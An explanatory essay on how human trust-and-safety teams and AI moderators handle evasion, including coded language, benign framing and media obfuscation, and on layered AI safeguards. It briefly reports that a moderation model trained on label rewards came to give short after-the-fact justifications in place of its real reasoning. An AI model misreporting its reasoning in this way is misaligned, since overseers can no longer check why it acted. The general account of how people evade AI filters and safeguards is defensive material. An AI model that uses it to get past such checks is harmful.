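# What AI moderation can learn from how human trust-and-safety teams handle evasion

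## How moderation works and how people evade it

Content moderation means checking what people post, advertise or send on an online service against the service's rules. A platform can remove an item that breaks a rule, show it to fewer people or suspend the account behind it. Trust and safety teams write the rules, look for violations and act on them. Blackwell (2025), in *Content Moderation Futures*, traces the term "trust and safety" to at least 1999, with the auction site eBay among its early users, and cites an estimate that more than 100,000 people work in the profession worldwide.

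Evasion means changing forbidden content or behaviour so that reviewers or automated systems let it through. Someone whose posts keep disappearing may change a spelling, phrase the message as a joke or alter a picture, and then post again. Trust-and-safety teams have dealt with evasion for two decades. AI models now do much of the reviewing, both of what users post on platforms and of what people ask AI systems to do. People disagree about how far those models should work the way human teams learned to work. The answer depends a good deal on who reviews a post and which mistakes are counted.

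Automated moderation is not new. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the digital-rights group EFF, describes its history. Early tools included spam filters, lists of banned keywords and software that recognised known child abuse images and terrorist content. In 2017 Facebook described its use of AI against extremist content as "fairly recent". A year later its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told US senators that of the Islamic State and al-Qaeda content the company removed, AI had flagged 99% before any person saw it. In 2020 the pandemic reduced the number of human reviewers at work while social media use rose. Platforms relied more on automation as a result, and they kept it afterwards.

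### The route of one post

If a teenager calls a classmate a witch in a comment on her Facebook photo, it is a joke if they are friends, but bullying if the teenager has pestered her for weeks. Meta's 2024 account of its review process, *How review teams work*, gives bullying as an example of a rule that needs extra context, because so much depends on the relationship between the two people.

Software scans the comment first. It removes clear violations automatically, and Meta says it catches the vast majority of violating content before any user complains. The witch comment is not a clear violation, so it stays up. When the classmate reports it, it joins a queue for human review. Meta ranks items in the queue by how much harm they could do, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break a rule, so an insult with a dozen views waits behind a video of violence that thousands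 of people are sharing.

Eventually a frontline reviewer, who often works for a contractor, opens the item. Meta reported in 2022 that its partner companies employed over 15,000 reviewers, and that its review teams worked at more than 20 sites and in over 50 languages. Firms that do this work include Accenture, Cognizant and TaskUs, and much of it goes to lower-wage countries. According to Blackwell, a typical reviewer judges hundreds of items a day, has seconds for each one and must memorise complex rules that change often. The review software helps a little. Meta's includes a search function for the rules, pop-up definitions of certain words and a tool that highlights slurs according to the region. The reviewer also marks which rule an item broke, and Meta uses that label to train its software, according to its *How technology helps prioritize review*.

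If the reviewer cannot tell whether the comment is a joke, they escalate the case, which means passing it to someone with more expertise, context or authority. At Meta, an uncertain item goes to a team with the right language and subject knowledge, and that team can pass it on to specialists in Global Operations or Content Policy. The policy team writes the rules, so an unusual enough case can lead to a new rule as well as a decision. Some cases go outside the company. Platforms in the United States report child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a clearinghouse that received over 20 million reports in 2024. *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler and colleagues, 2026) counts such organisations, academic researchers and government agencies as part of the same defence.

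If the comment is removed, its author can ask for a review of the decision, called an appeal. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), people make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. However, Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* that users who appeal often reach only more AI.

Meta is shrinking the frontline stage by cutting back on contractors and relying more on tools built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that LLMs have already taken over half of all human review requests. Under Meta's plan, people will still write the rules, test the systems,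 make the highest-stakes decisions and inform the police. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some of them told the Guardian they now work in "skeleton teams". Meta responds that in its latest tests the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

Other services leave much of the work to volunteers. Reddit consists of thousands of communities, each with its own rules and unpaid moderators. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, describes her work as a moderator of AskHistorians, a forum where experts answer questions about the past. Her team removes every answer that is not thorough, and since late 2022 it has also had to identify answers written by AI. The moderators sometimes mistake a real person for a bot and ban them. Banned users can appeal, but Gilbert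 has seen people leave the community after a false accusation.

### Three automated tools

Hash matching compares a short fingerprint of a file with the fingerprints of known forbidden files, so a platform can find copies of an image or video that someone has already identified.

A classifier is a model trained to score content for one kind of violation. To build one, developers have people label many posts as violations or not, then adjust the model until its scores agree with the labels. The classifier might give the witch comment a score of 0.6 for bullying. The platform decides how to act on the scores. It could remove anything above 0.95, send anything between 0.5 and 0.95 to a person and leave the rest alone. Kelley and colleagues name classifiers and user reports as the usual defence against hate and harassment, where the wording varies too much for fingerprints to work. Against scams,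 platforms also use classifiers that score accounts. These use account-level signals, meaning evidence about who is acting and how, such as an account's history, its links to other accounts and the timing of its posts.

A classifier learns a rule only from labeled examples, so a change of policy can require new labels and more training, as Mazzoni and Failla (2026) point out in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe the labeling process at Meta in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*. Policy makers first label a few hundred examples to set the standard. They then spend a couple of months training expert reviewers, who produce a few hundred labels a week. Collecting a few thousand good labels usually takes several months, and a new code word can spread widely in that time.

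An LLM moderator is a large language model that reads a written policy and an item and decides whether the item breaks the policy. When the rule changes, the platform edits the policy text. In the system Liu and colleagues describe, the model receives an instruction, the policy and the content, and can also receive the user's name, profile text, stated country, follower count and recent posts. It works through the policy step by step in writing, then gives a label, "violation" or "no violation", and a probability *p* that the content is a violation. The platform acts when *p* reaches a threshold *τ*, which it sets using test examples, based on how many wrongful flags it will accept for each violation caught. For the witch comment, the recent posts would matter most, since five earlier insults to the same girl would clear up what the comment alone leaves unclear.

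The model's written reasoning has usually reached a conclusion before the model gives its label, so the probability *p* bunches near 0 or 1 and moving the threshold changes little. Liu and colleagues get a better spread by running the model several times on the same item and averaging the results. They also found that when they trained a model with rewards only for correct labels, its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50 and increasingly became justifications made to fit the label. A person who checks such an explanation may learn little about why the model flagged the post.

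The policies are long. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, counted about 3,000 words for the social network Bluesky and over 26,000 for Meta. They tested several LLM moderators on Bluesky posts and found that the detail helped. With only a short definition of each forbidden category, the models flagged far too many posts, and adding the detailed rules roughly halved the number of flags. But when asked to cite the rules behind their decisions, two of the models each cited only about half of the 177 rules. Giving models past decisions instead of written rules worked about as well, but made freely downloadable models more than six times slower.

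Some researchers doubt that a written policy governs an LLM as it is meant to govern a human reviewer. In *Bending the Rules*, the legal scholars Keydar, Mor and colleagues (2026) argue that platforms publish firm rules while LLMs enforce something looser, a mass of tiny distinctions that they call "rules by the millions" and that largely escapes oversight. Neumann and Turk (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, likewise hold that a policy in the prompt cannot fully control what the model does. For example, LLMs can confuse quoting a slur with using one, though researchers whose work was covered by Tech Policy Press substantially reduced these errors by having the model reason in steps.

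Cost also limits the use of LLM moderators. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) covers two that anyone can download. In the hardest test, which required labeling each item correctly under several policies at once, the larger model succeeded on 46.3% of items, against 32.5% for the general model that OpenAI had adapted. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the LLM moderators are too slow and expensive to read everything on a platform. Moderation tools therefore tend to work in layers. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers* (Wisniak, 2025) describes how developers intend this to work, with cheap tools handling spam and other simple cases and LLMs handling those that need interpretation.

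### The same stages in AI safeguards

AI safeguards are systems that screen what people ask an AI model and what it answers. A safeguard checks each request, and if the request passes, the model writes an answer, which the safeguard can also check. Llama Guard, an early safeguard from Meta, is an LLM that classifies both requests and answers using a list of unsafe categories in its prompt.

OpenAI uses the same layers that a platform does. Small, fast classifiers flag content for closer review, and an LLM moderator called Safety Reasoner then judges it against a policy. In some cases Safety Reasoner runs alongside the conversation, so the user does not have to wait, and OpenAI can still step in if it detects something unsafe. Safety reasoning has used up to 16% of total computing power in recent launches, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy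 Rules on the Fly*. As on a platform, staff can then examine a flagged conversation, consult a specialist in biology or computer security, and suspend the account, and the user can appeal.

Chatbot moderation mostly lacks user reports. Someone who sees a harmful post may report it, but a chatbot conversation usually has only one human reader, who wanted the answer, so the automated screen has to find nearly everything. The harm also arises differently. An insulting comment hurts the victim when they read it, whereas a request to an AI system may be a harmless sentence that is dangerous only because of what someone could do with the answer.

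Developers nevertheless build models for both settings. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, for example, is meant to filter an LLM's inputs and outputs and to label content on platforms. But results in one setting are a poor guide to results in the other. Majumdar and colleagues tested Llama Guard on randomly chosen Bluesky posts and measured its F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if a system catches most violations and rarely flags anything else. Llama Guard scored 0.14, while the general-purpose model it is built on scored 0.44. Giving Llama Guard Bluesky's full policy did not close the gap.

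### Three kinds of evasion

Coded language consists of words, spellings, emoji or allusions that insiders understand and reviewers may miss, such as "unalive" for "kill" or "die". Coded language meant to avoid automated moderation is usually called algospeak.

Benign framing presents forbidden content, or a harmful request, as something allowed, often as news, satire, education, research or ordinary business. In an early test, Meta's newer AI systems caught a website that posed as a popular sporting goods shop. They identified it from the combination of the shop's real logo, unusually low prices and a suspicious web address.

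Media obfuscation means altering an image, recording or video so that detection misses it while people still understand it. For example, a football fan might flip a clip of a goal left to right, hoping that a copyright check will not recognise it.

These tactics need different defences. A reviewer who knows the slang will recognise a coded word, but knowing slang doesn't help with the false shop, which uses only ordinary words and hides its purpose. The flipped clip may fool software but will fool hardly any people. All three tactics also appear in requests to AI systems.

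Many people who disguise their words have nothing harmful to hide. A woman who has lost her brother to suicide may write "unalived" in a support group because she believes the platform will bury a post that says "suicide". Her readers know what she means, and she is only trying to get past a filter she considers clumsy. A drug dealer who advertises in emoji is also trying to get past the filter, but to sell drugs. Software that treats odd spelling as a warning sign will treat them both as suspicious.

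The woman's worry is reasonable. EFF cites findings that automated moderation has suppressed legitimate LGBTQ content, and that removing extremist material has also removed possible evidence of serious crimes. Meta tells its reviewers that a word historically used as a racial slur may be hate speech from one person and self-empowerment from another. A platform that banned "unalive" would take down posts from bereaved people, and everyone else would switch to a new word. Disguised wording shows that someone expected the plain version to be blocked, but the platform still has to decide whether the plain version would have done any harm.

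### Counting the mistakes

A false positive is an innocent item that a system flags, and a false negative is a violation that it misses. False positives make the news, but false negatives attract less notice because nobody receives a message about a post that the system missed. In the autumn of 2026, Meta's platforms restricted the campaign of Brazil's president Lula, the American protest coalition No Kings and a Senate candidate in Florida. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that Meta blamed errors in its systems each time.

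Two measures of a moderation system's performance are recall, the share of all violations that it catches, and precision, the share of flagged items that are violations. Precision is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, which is the share of innocent items that the system flags. When violations are rare, a system can have a low false-positive rate and still have low precision.

If 0.1% of 10 million posts break a rule, there are 10,000 violations and 9,990,000 acceptable posts. That proportion is realistic: Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) singles out problem areas where prevalence, the estimated share of content or views that breaks the rules, ran from about 0.07% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. A classifier with 90% recall catches 9,000 of the violations. Even with a false-positive rate of only 1%, it also flags 99,900 acceptable posts. Its precision,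 the share of flagged posts that actually break a rule, is therefore 9,000 out of 108,900, or about 8%.

The Bluesky study shows the same effect in real posts. Human annotators judged 2.7% of 1,000 random posts unsafe. The best model tested, Google's Gemini 3.5, had a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 0.55, which means it flagged about 18 of the 27 unsafe posts and about 15 of the 973 safe ones. The recall figure is rough because the sample contained so few unsafe posts. The false-positive rate was roughly 1.5%, but nearly half of the flags were still wrong. On a second set, of posts that Bluesky had already labelled, precision rose to 0.88, even though the model flagged around two thirds of the safe posts, many of them presumably borderline. Precision rose because 84% of the set was unsafe, so most flags were bound to be right. A precision figure therefore means little unless one knows how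 common violations were in the test.

Meta's published precision is far higher than 8%, at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, but it covers the content Meta acted on after both software and reviewers had done their work. To reach 91% in the example above without losing any recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one innocent post in 11,000. Platforms can reach that precision by removing content automatically only when the score is very high and sending doubtful cases for another look, but a stricter threshold also misses more violations. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1% of everything people posted, but people posted hundreds of billions of items that quarter, so a 0.1% ceiling would still allow hundreds of millions of mistakes.

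If some of the rule-breakers in this example evade the classifier by using a new code word, its recall falls from 90% to 60%, while its results for innocent posts stay the same.

| | Before evasion | After evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 60% |
| Violations caught | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| Violations missed | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Innocent posts flagged | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| All flagged posts | 108,900 | 105,900 |
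| Precision | 8.3% | 5.7% |

Missed violations have quadrupled, but flagged posts have dropped by less than 3%. If the platform removes every post the classifier flags, a dashboard that counts removals would barely change. If reviewers check every flag first, confirmed violations would fall by a third. That drop would be noticeable, but it would look the same if fewer people were breaking the rule, so a manager could easily mistake it for good news.

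Many of the figures platforms publish have this blind spot. Meta's *Precision* explains that the company estimates precision from samples of content it has acted on, so posts it missed are never in the sample. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that Meta removed over 159 million scam advertisements in 2025 and caught 92% of them before anyone reported them. This 92% is also a share of only what Meta removed, as Zuckerberg's 99% was a share of the extremist content Facebook removed. Removing less content also improves some of the figures. When Meta announced that it was making fewer mistakes, Social Media Today pointed out that a company that takes down far less content will naturally take down less by mistake, and that Meta's proactive detection of bullying had dropped by 20% over the same period.

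On the random posts, Bluesky's own moderation system had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.12. Every post it labelled was a violation, but it missed nearly nine in ten violations. Majumdar and colleagues could identify the misses only because they had read all 1,000 posts themselves, including those Bluesky had not labelled.

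## The main views on how much human practice AI moderation should keep

Platforms seldom measure what they miss, so people can disagree about whether the same moderation system works. They also disagree about whether AI should copy it. Meta argues that AI should take over most of the reviewing. Civil-liberties groups, and the board that Meta created to review its decisions, want people to keep making the hard judgements and users to keep a way to be heard. Many engineers see evasion as a security problem, much like fraud, and care most about how quickly a defence can change. Some people with long experience in trust and safety doubt that their field is a good model.

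These views overlap. The board likes much of Meta's plan, for example, and Meta borrows some of the engineers' arguments. But the views lead to different advice on how to respond when somebody finds a new way past the filter.

### AI should do most of the reviewing

A dealer who advertises pills with emoji can switch to a new emoji in a minute. A company with reviewers at more than 20 sites then has to notice the switch, write guidance, translate it and train everybody. This difference in speed is a large part of the case for AI. When Meta (2026) announced its shift to AI review in March, it said software was better suited to repetitive review of graphic content and to areas where opponents keep changing their tactics, such as scams and drug sales.

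Software can also detect suspicious combinations of actions that a human reviewer might miss. In one of Meta's tests, somebody logged in to an account from a new place, changed the password and edited the profile. Each action is common on its own, but the AI system identified the sequence as an account theft and stopped it.

Meta makes a similar argument about languages. Its earlier tools covered about 80, and it says the new systems work in languages that 98% of people online speak. When violence breaks out somewhere, a company needs time to find and train more reviewers who know the local language, but it can run more copies of a model the same afternoon. Meta also says the models can adapt to changes in regional slang, emoji meanings and code words.

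Meta promised to deploy AI moderation systems only after they had consistently done better than its current methods. The usual alternative to a model is a hurried contractor, so a model could make many mistakes and still be an improvement.

Meta has published some supporting test results, most of them in the March announcement. Each lacks information a reader would need to judge it.

| Meta's result | What Meta has not published |
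|---|---|
| The systems stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught | How many attempts got through, and how many honest messages the systems blocked |
| User reports of the most impersonated celebrities fell by over 80% | Whether impersonation of less famous people also fell |
| The systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as review teams, with a mistake rate more than 60% lower | How many posts Meta tested, and whether people and software judged the same ones |
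| Views of ads with scams and other serious violations fell by 7% | Whether the drop lasted once the scammers adapted |
| On average, the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations | Who decided the correct answers, and how results varied by language and by rule |

In June, before outsiders had filled these gaps, LLMs were already handling about half of Meta's human review requests, and the company planned to raise that share above 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. These figures come from a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. The headline of Hutchinson (2026), *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, misstates the plan as replacing 90% of the staff rather than 90% of certain review work. Hutchinson also recalls that hackers had recently tricked Meta's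 AI support bot into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. According to the Financial Times, Meta expects the change to save it billions of dollars a year, but Meta disputes that cost is the reason and cites quality instead.

Its main evidence for quality is the 13% and 10% figures in the last row of the table. Meta gave these figures in June and repeated them in November, when it attributed them to its "latest tests". Around June, it also told staff to stop using Google's Gemini for moderation and switch to its own model, Muse Spark. If the figures come from tests of Gemini, they are weak evidence of how well the current model moderates.

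An average improvement can also hide worse results in some languages. Suppose people make 1,000 mistakes in a test, 900 in widely spoken languages and 100 in less common ones. A model that makes 20% fewer mistakes in the widely spoken languages and 50% more in the others makes 720 plus 150, or 870. That is 13% fewer overall, but speakers of the less common languages are much worse off. Nobody outside Meta can tell whether something like this has happened, though Meta's own employees report that the systems handle nuance worst outside English.

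According to heise online, the models learned partly from human reviewers' decisions on appeals. If Meta also used such decisions as the correct answers in its test, the test measured how well a model imitates Meta's appeal reviewers, including any mistakes they tend to make.

For evasion, the most important omission may be change over time. A scammer whose advertisement disappears will write another one, so a model that beats reviewers on last month's scams might not beat them on next month's. Meta's argument, which is largely about speed, implies that it would, but a single comparison on a fixed set of posts can't settle that. Meta would need to publish how long each new trick kept working against human reviewers and how long new tricks keep working against AI.

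### People should keep the judgement

The Oversight Board is a panel of outside experts that Meta set up to review its content decisions. Its four co-chairs, including Aswad and Carozza, responded to the March announcement within days in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* and welcomed much of it. They thought advanced AI could reduce wrongful removals, give users better explanations, spare reviewers some of the worst material and improve moderation in languages that have little text for training models.

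The co-chairs also wrote that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and can be biased or make things up. They worried that the company's fixes for these flaws may not keep up in a sudden crisis. They were also uneasy about LLMs in effect deciding what people may say without human rights at the centre of the design.

However, they asked for independent oversight whether people or AI do the moderating, and for Meta to publish the results of its tests and red-teaming across cultures and conflict zones, rather than for a person to read every post. So the case for due process does not depend on people being more accurate than software. A shopkeeper whose account disappears would want to know why, and want somebody to listen, even if the system that suspended it were right 99% of the time.

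The Oversight Board has since begun to study this question. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (October 2026), it announced research that will lead to guidance for the whole industry. It asked the public how LLM moderation compares with classifiers and human reviewers, how platforms should route cases and pass difficult ones to people, how appeals should work, and how to audit the result. Meta has given the Board early access to its new system, a level of access few outsiders get. Because that access is confidential, readers of the eventual report will have to trust the Board's account unless Meta also publishes the underlying results.

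EFF goes further and wants automation to help moderators rather than replace them. Software would flag and rank posts, while people would interpret context, handle sensitive cases and improve the software. EFF also wants human moderators to decide appeals promptly. It draws on the Santa Clara Principles, a set of standards for platforms, which would allow automated removal only where a company has good reason to be confident in its accuracy. It also urges lawmakers not to pass laws that would in practice force platforms to automate.

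As evidence, EFF cites internal Meta documents, leaked by the whistleblower Frances Haugen, which showed that the company's terrorism filters wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic content 77% of the time. Those filters are older than today's LLM moderators, so the figure is a poor guide to current accuracy, but it is better evidence of how badly a filter can treat one group of users before the public finds out. Newer models may have trouble with the same groups because of poorly labeled data. EFF points to research by the Center for Democracy and Technology that found inconsistent and inaccurate labels in datasets for Maghrebi Arabic and Kiswahili, partly because companies hire so few annotators who speak them.

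EFF accepts that automation spares reviewers from disturbing material, but notes that the people who label examples for the models have to look at similar material.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) would also give AI a large role, but in different tasks from Meta. Wisniak and colleagues at ECNL reviewed over 200 papers and concluded that LLMs are most promising as support for fair procedure. They could sort complex cases, explain decisions, speed up appeals and find recurring errors. ECNL considers them dangerous as blunt removal tools. Posts about protest and dissent are often scarce in LLMs' training data, so a model may misread them. Most platforms also build on one of a few large models, so a weakness in one model could silence the same activists on several sites at once. EFF, usually an ally of ECNL, wants humans to decide appeals, whereas ECNL sees a good use for AI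 there.

Some of the people who do the work share these concerns. Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the shift to AI had been a mess, according to Harrison Dupré. Some teams had lost half their staff. One employee had repeatedly tried to raise a problem with another team before learning that it no longer existed. Another said that even users who know someone at Meta now find it very hard to reach a person who can help with a complicated case. These are anonymous accounts from people whose colleagues have lost their jobs, and Meta denies that its moderation is dysfunctional. But the missing teams are a concrete complaint, and an accuracy test would not reveal the problem, because a model can be right more often than people even if no team is available to handle the cases it gets wrong.

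bdnews24.com's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's story, reports that the outside monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's services in 2025, about 18 a month, and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about 110 a month. However, the group can count only the cases it hears about, and it probably hears about more as it becomes better known. The totals also don't separate decisions by AI from decisions by people, so they are only a reason to look more closely at what changed in 2026.

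At TikTok, the debate is about what the remaining human moderators do. In *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI*, Elton (2026) interviewed Lynda Ouazar, who worked for the company for three years and describes moderators as its "front line". TikTok announced plans in August 2025 to lay off hundreds of moderators in London. It removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and says that automated tools removed over 97% of them. The other 3% could still amount to as many as 5.6 million videos in three months, or about 60,000 a day. Ouazar argues that these are the videos the software let through. They include child abuse, terrorism and self-harm. Like Meta's 92% for scam advertisements, the 97% is a share of removals only.

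The usual compromise is to let software handle the easy cases and people the hard ones. A hate speech specialist in the workshops that Kelley and colleagues ran described how this could go wrong. Software would remove the obvious abuse, leaving people with coded messages that make sense only in context, some of which look to an outsider like "just a poem somebody wrote". An executive comparing the two on a spreadsheet would see cheap computers catching the worst content and expensive humans reviewing what look like poems, and would fire the humans. This is a prediction and not a finding, but it suggests that the better people are at noticing subtle violations, the harder it is to show a manager why they are needed.

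### Evasion as a security problem

Both of these views treat moderation mainly as judging posts correctly. Engineers who fight spam and fraud tend instead to assume that any filter will eventually fail, because the people trying to get past it study it and adapt. They ask how much harm gets through before the next fix.

Three Facebook engineers, Stein, Chen and Mangla, set out this approach in *Facebook Immune System* (2011). By then the company's automated defences were making about 25 billion checks a day. The paper describes the contest as a cycle with four phases:

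- Attack: a scammer finds a message that works and sends it widely.
- Detect: the company notices, but the scam is still running.
- Defend: the company blocks it, and the scammer's returns collapse.
- Mutate: the scammer works out what changed, alters the scam and starts again.

The defender wants attack and detection to be short and the other two phases to be long, and the attacker wants the opposite. If a scam runs for *A* hours before the block takes effect, and the scammer then needs *M* hours to get round the block, the scam is live for a fraction *A* / (*A* + *M*) of the time. With *A* at 10 hours and *M* at 5, it is live for two thirds of the time. If the company responds faster and cuts *A* to 2 hours, that share falls to 29%. If it also makes the block harder to get round, raising *M* to 20 hours, the share falls to 9%. The company achieves this without getting any better at recognising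 a brand-new scam.

To raise that expense, Stein and colleagues advise building defences on whatever takes the attacker the most money and time to change. A scammer can reword a message for free, but has to spend money and time to get a new phone number, a new bank account and a set of old, respectable-looking profiles. Engineers therefore rely heavily on account-level signals, and Meta's example of the stolen account reflects the same approach.

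AI developers have adopted much of this. OpenAI has a layered system, and since 2024 it has also published reports on networks of accounts it banned for scams, hacking and covert propaganda, the kind of investigative work that platforms have done for years. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a similar plan from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for handling requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic would make the model harder to trick, watch for tricks that still succeed, and then improve the defences. When it discovers a new trick, it can have AI write many variations and train a new classifier on them. It also runs a bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report weaknesses.

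Generating examples shortens the slowest step in the older process, the months spent collecting labels from expert reviewers, because a company needs only a few real examples to start from. But the generated examples may resemble one another more than they resemble the evasion tactics people try next.

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) shows how layering classifiers keeps costs down. A light classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a heavier classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the conversation that led to it. The whole system cost about a fortieth as much to run as a heavy classifier applied to everything, and it refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Even at that low rate, if only one request in a million is truly dangerous, nearly all of the 500 refusals per million requests are mistakes.

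Layered checks also improve accuracy if they fail in different ways. If three checks each miss 20% of violations and their mistakes are unrelated, only 0.8% of violations (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three. But if all three read the same text and the same framing fools them all, close to 20% still get through. A second LLM reading the same message may therefore add less than a check on the account's age or on where the money goes. The scam experts in the workshops said their investigations follow communications networks and financial flows as well as messages, and they thought AI could help with those too.

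These experts were also fairly calm about the future. "They get better, we get better," one said. Kelley and colleagues explain that scammers and their opponents had both used automation for years, so the experts expected new AI tools to help each side and leave the uneasy balance roughly unchanged. A child-safety expert was less confident. Today's detectors of AI-made abuse images rely on how current image generators work, and this expert feared that a new type of generator would make them all obsolete at once. Kelley and colleagues also note that attackers have a lasting advantage, because they need only one method that works while defenders have to prepare for all of them.

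The security view is a good guide to spam and fraud, but it fits less well when the person avoiding the filter has done nothing wrong. A system that measures its success by how quickly it defeats each new wording would count the bereaved woman who writes "unalived" as an opponent. A company that changes its defences overnight also can't easily tell users what the rules are. Users like the shopkeeper with the suspended account want to know why they were blocked, but the company has a reason not to tell them, because an explanation helps scammers get around the block sooner.

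### Platform practice as a doubtful model

Some of the people who know human trust-and-safety work best are not sure it ever worked well enough to be a standard, although the discussion so far has assumed that it is worth keeping, replacing or speeding up.

Between March 2024 and January 2025, Kelley and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, held five workshops with 43 experts from 15 countries. Each workshop lasted six hours and covered one field: child safety, election integrity, hate and harassment, scams or violent extremism. The experts came from companies, universities and civil society, and some had backgrounds in law enforcement or journalism. They described memorable experiences with generative AI, heard a talk about it, and discussed what they expected in the next year or two and how attackers might use the technology. Each expert then wrote an optimistic story, set two years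 ahead, about AI preventing harm in their field. The researchers looked for common themes in the transcripts, cards and stories.

Some participants called the existing arrangement a failed system. They mostly meant that companies had given it too little money and attention for the workload, which generative AI was now increasing. A child-safety expert said the workload sometimes grew by a couple of hundred percent a year while resources stagnated. If work triples every year and the staff stays the same size, each person has nine times as much to do after two years, and even a sensible procedure will soon fail.

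The experts' complaints varied by field. Fingerprinting known files had worked fairly well against child abuse images because a limited number of them, perhaps several hundred thousand, kept circulating. AI can produce unlimited new ones, so the experts expected that the whole defence would need rebuilding. Election specialists said there had been few effective remedies for false claims even before generative AI, and that a platform team often could not match a foreign government. Specialists in hate and harassment said their defences had already failed and that new attacks might overwhelm them. Only the scam experts described something like an even contest. Kelley and colleagues warn that a method that works in one field may not work in another, although platforms often use the same structure and workflow for all of them.

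This matters for AI because AI moderators learn directly from human practice. Meta's models learned from its reviewers' past decisions. If those reviewers rushed or misunderstood a dialect, the models could have learned the same mistakes and could now repeat them across far more posts. A model that was 13% better than such reviewers would be an improvement, but the reviewers' decisions would still not be a good target.

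It is also hard to show that much of the older practice worked. Checks like the one on Bluesky's random posts are rare, and after twenty years there is still little published evidence about which procedures reduce harm.

The workshops do not provide that evidence. They recorded the beliefs of one small group of experts per field, and Kelley and colleagues acknowledge that the design may have influenced what participants said. All the sessions took place in Google's offices, and participants knew the company was involved. People also tend to think their own field deserves more money. However, the final exercise called for hopeful stories, so it is unlikely to have produced the talk of failure. The sessions ended more than a year before Meta announced its shift to AI review, and opinions on what AI can handle may have changed since then.

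The experts were already divided. Some hoped AI would eventually handle cases that depend on culture and context, which they thought would transform moderation, particularly in languages for which platforms have hardly any reviewers. Others thought human assessment would remain essential. One experienced moderator said that easy cases are satisfying to deal with, and that they also help new moderators learn a community's limits and discuss them with colleagues. If software takes all the easy cases, moderators may never get the practice they need for the hard ones.

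Some evidence suggests that even a poor human system has an effect. Elon Musk dismantled much of the trust-and-safety operation at Twitter, now X, after buying it in 2022. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, published by the digital-rights network APC, cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that the use of derogatory terms then rose by 58% for gay men and 62% for transgender people. This rise would be surprising if the staff had been useless, but Musk also let banned accounts return and described moderation as censorship, so nobody can say how much of it came from losing the staff.

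APC says that human moderation suffered from chronic understaffing, inconsistent enforcement and slow appeals, above all outside rich countries. It still regards Meta's job cuts of May 2026, which reached the teams responsible for platform integrity, as a danger to public safety in South Asia. Meta could accept all these criticisms and conclude instead that AI should take over sooner. The right conclusion depends on whether the old system failed because people are bad at this work or because there were too few of them, and the complaints in the workshops point mostly to understaffing.

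Kelley and colleagues want AI developers to borrow more from trust and safety. They suggest that trust-and-safety experts, who deal with coded language every day, should help write the tests for AI safeguards. They also report these experts' complaint that a model that refuses every topic involving children blocks both abusers and people trying to protect children. The experts may therefore have more to offer AI developers than their employers' procedures do.

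### Where the views part

The disagreements come down to six points, and there is at least some evidence on each.

1. Meta says its models can keep up with new code words and slang. The Oversight Board's co-chairs say that AI still struggles with coded language.
2. Reviewers have traditionally judged a post by reading it in context. Security engineers doubt that the content can reveal a harmful purpose that someone has taken care to hide, and would look at the account.
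3. Child-safety experts expect a flood of new images to overwhelm fingerprints of known files, which leaves open how far platforms can repair that defence for altered images, audio and video and how far they need a different one.
4. Meta would reserve people for the highest-stakes decisions. EFF would send them anything sensitive or dependent on context, which is a much larger number of cases.
5. EFF wants human moderators to decide appeals, and ECNL thinks AI could make appeals faster. From a security standpoint, an appeal is also a chance for an attacker to learn how the defence works or to talk a way back in.
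6. Meta tests its own systems and publishes selected results. The Oversight Board wants outside scrutiny and full publication, while security teams put more trust in people who keep trying to break the system.

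## Can AI keep up with coded language?

People use coded language even for something as mild as a bad restaurant review. Some Chinese-speaking customers on Google Maps write "newspaper eat" because the Chinese for "not tasty", said quickly, sounds like the words for "newspaper" and "eat". Other Chinese speakers understand the warning, but it reads as nonsense to the owner and in machine translation. Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, collected hundreds of coded reviews and point out that an openly negative review can bring social pressure or retaliation.

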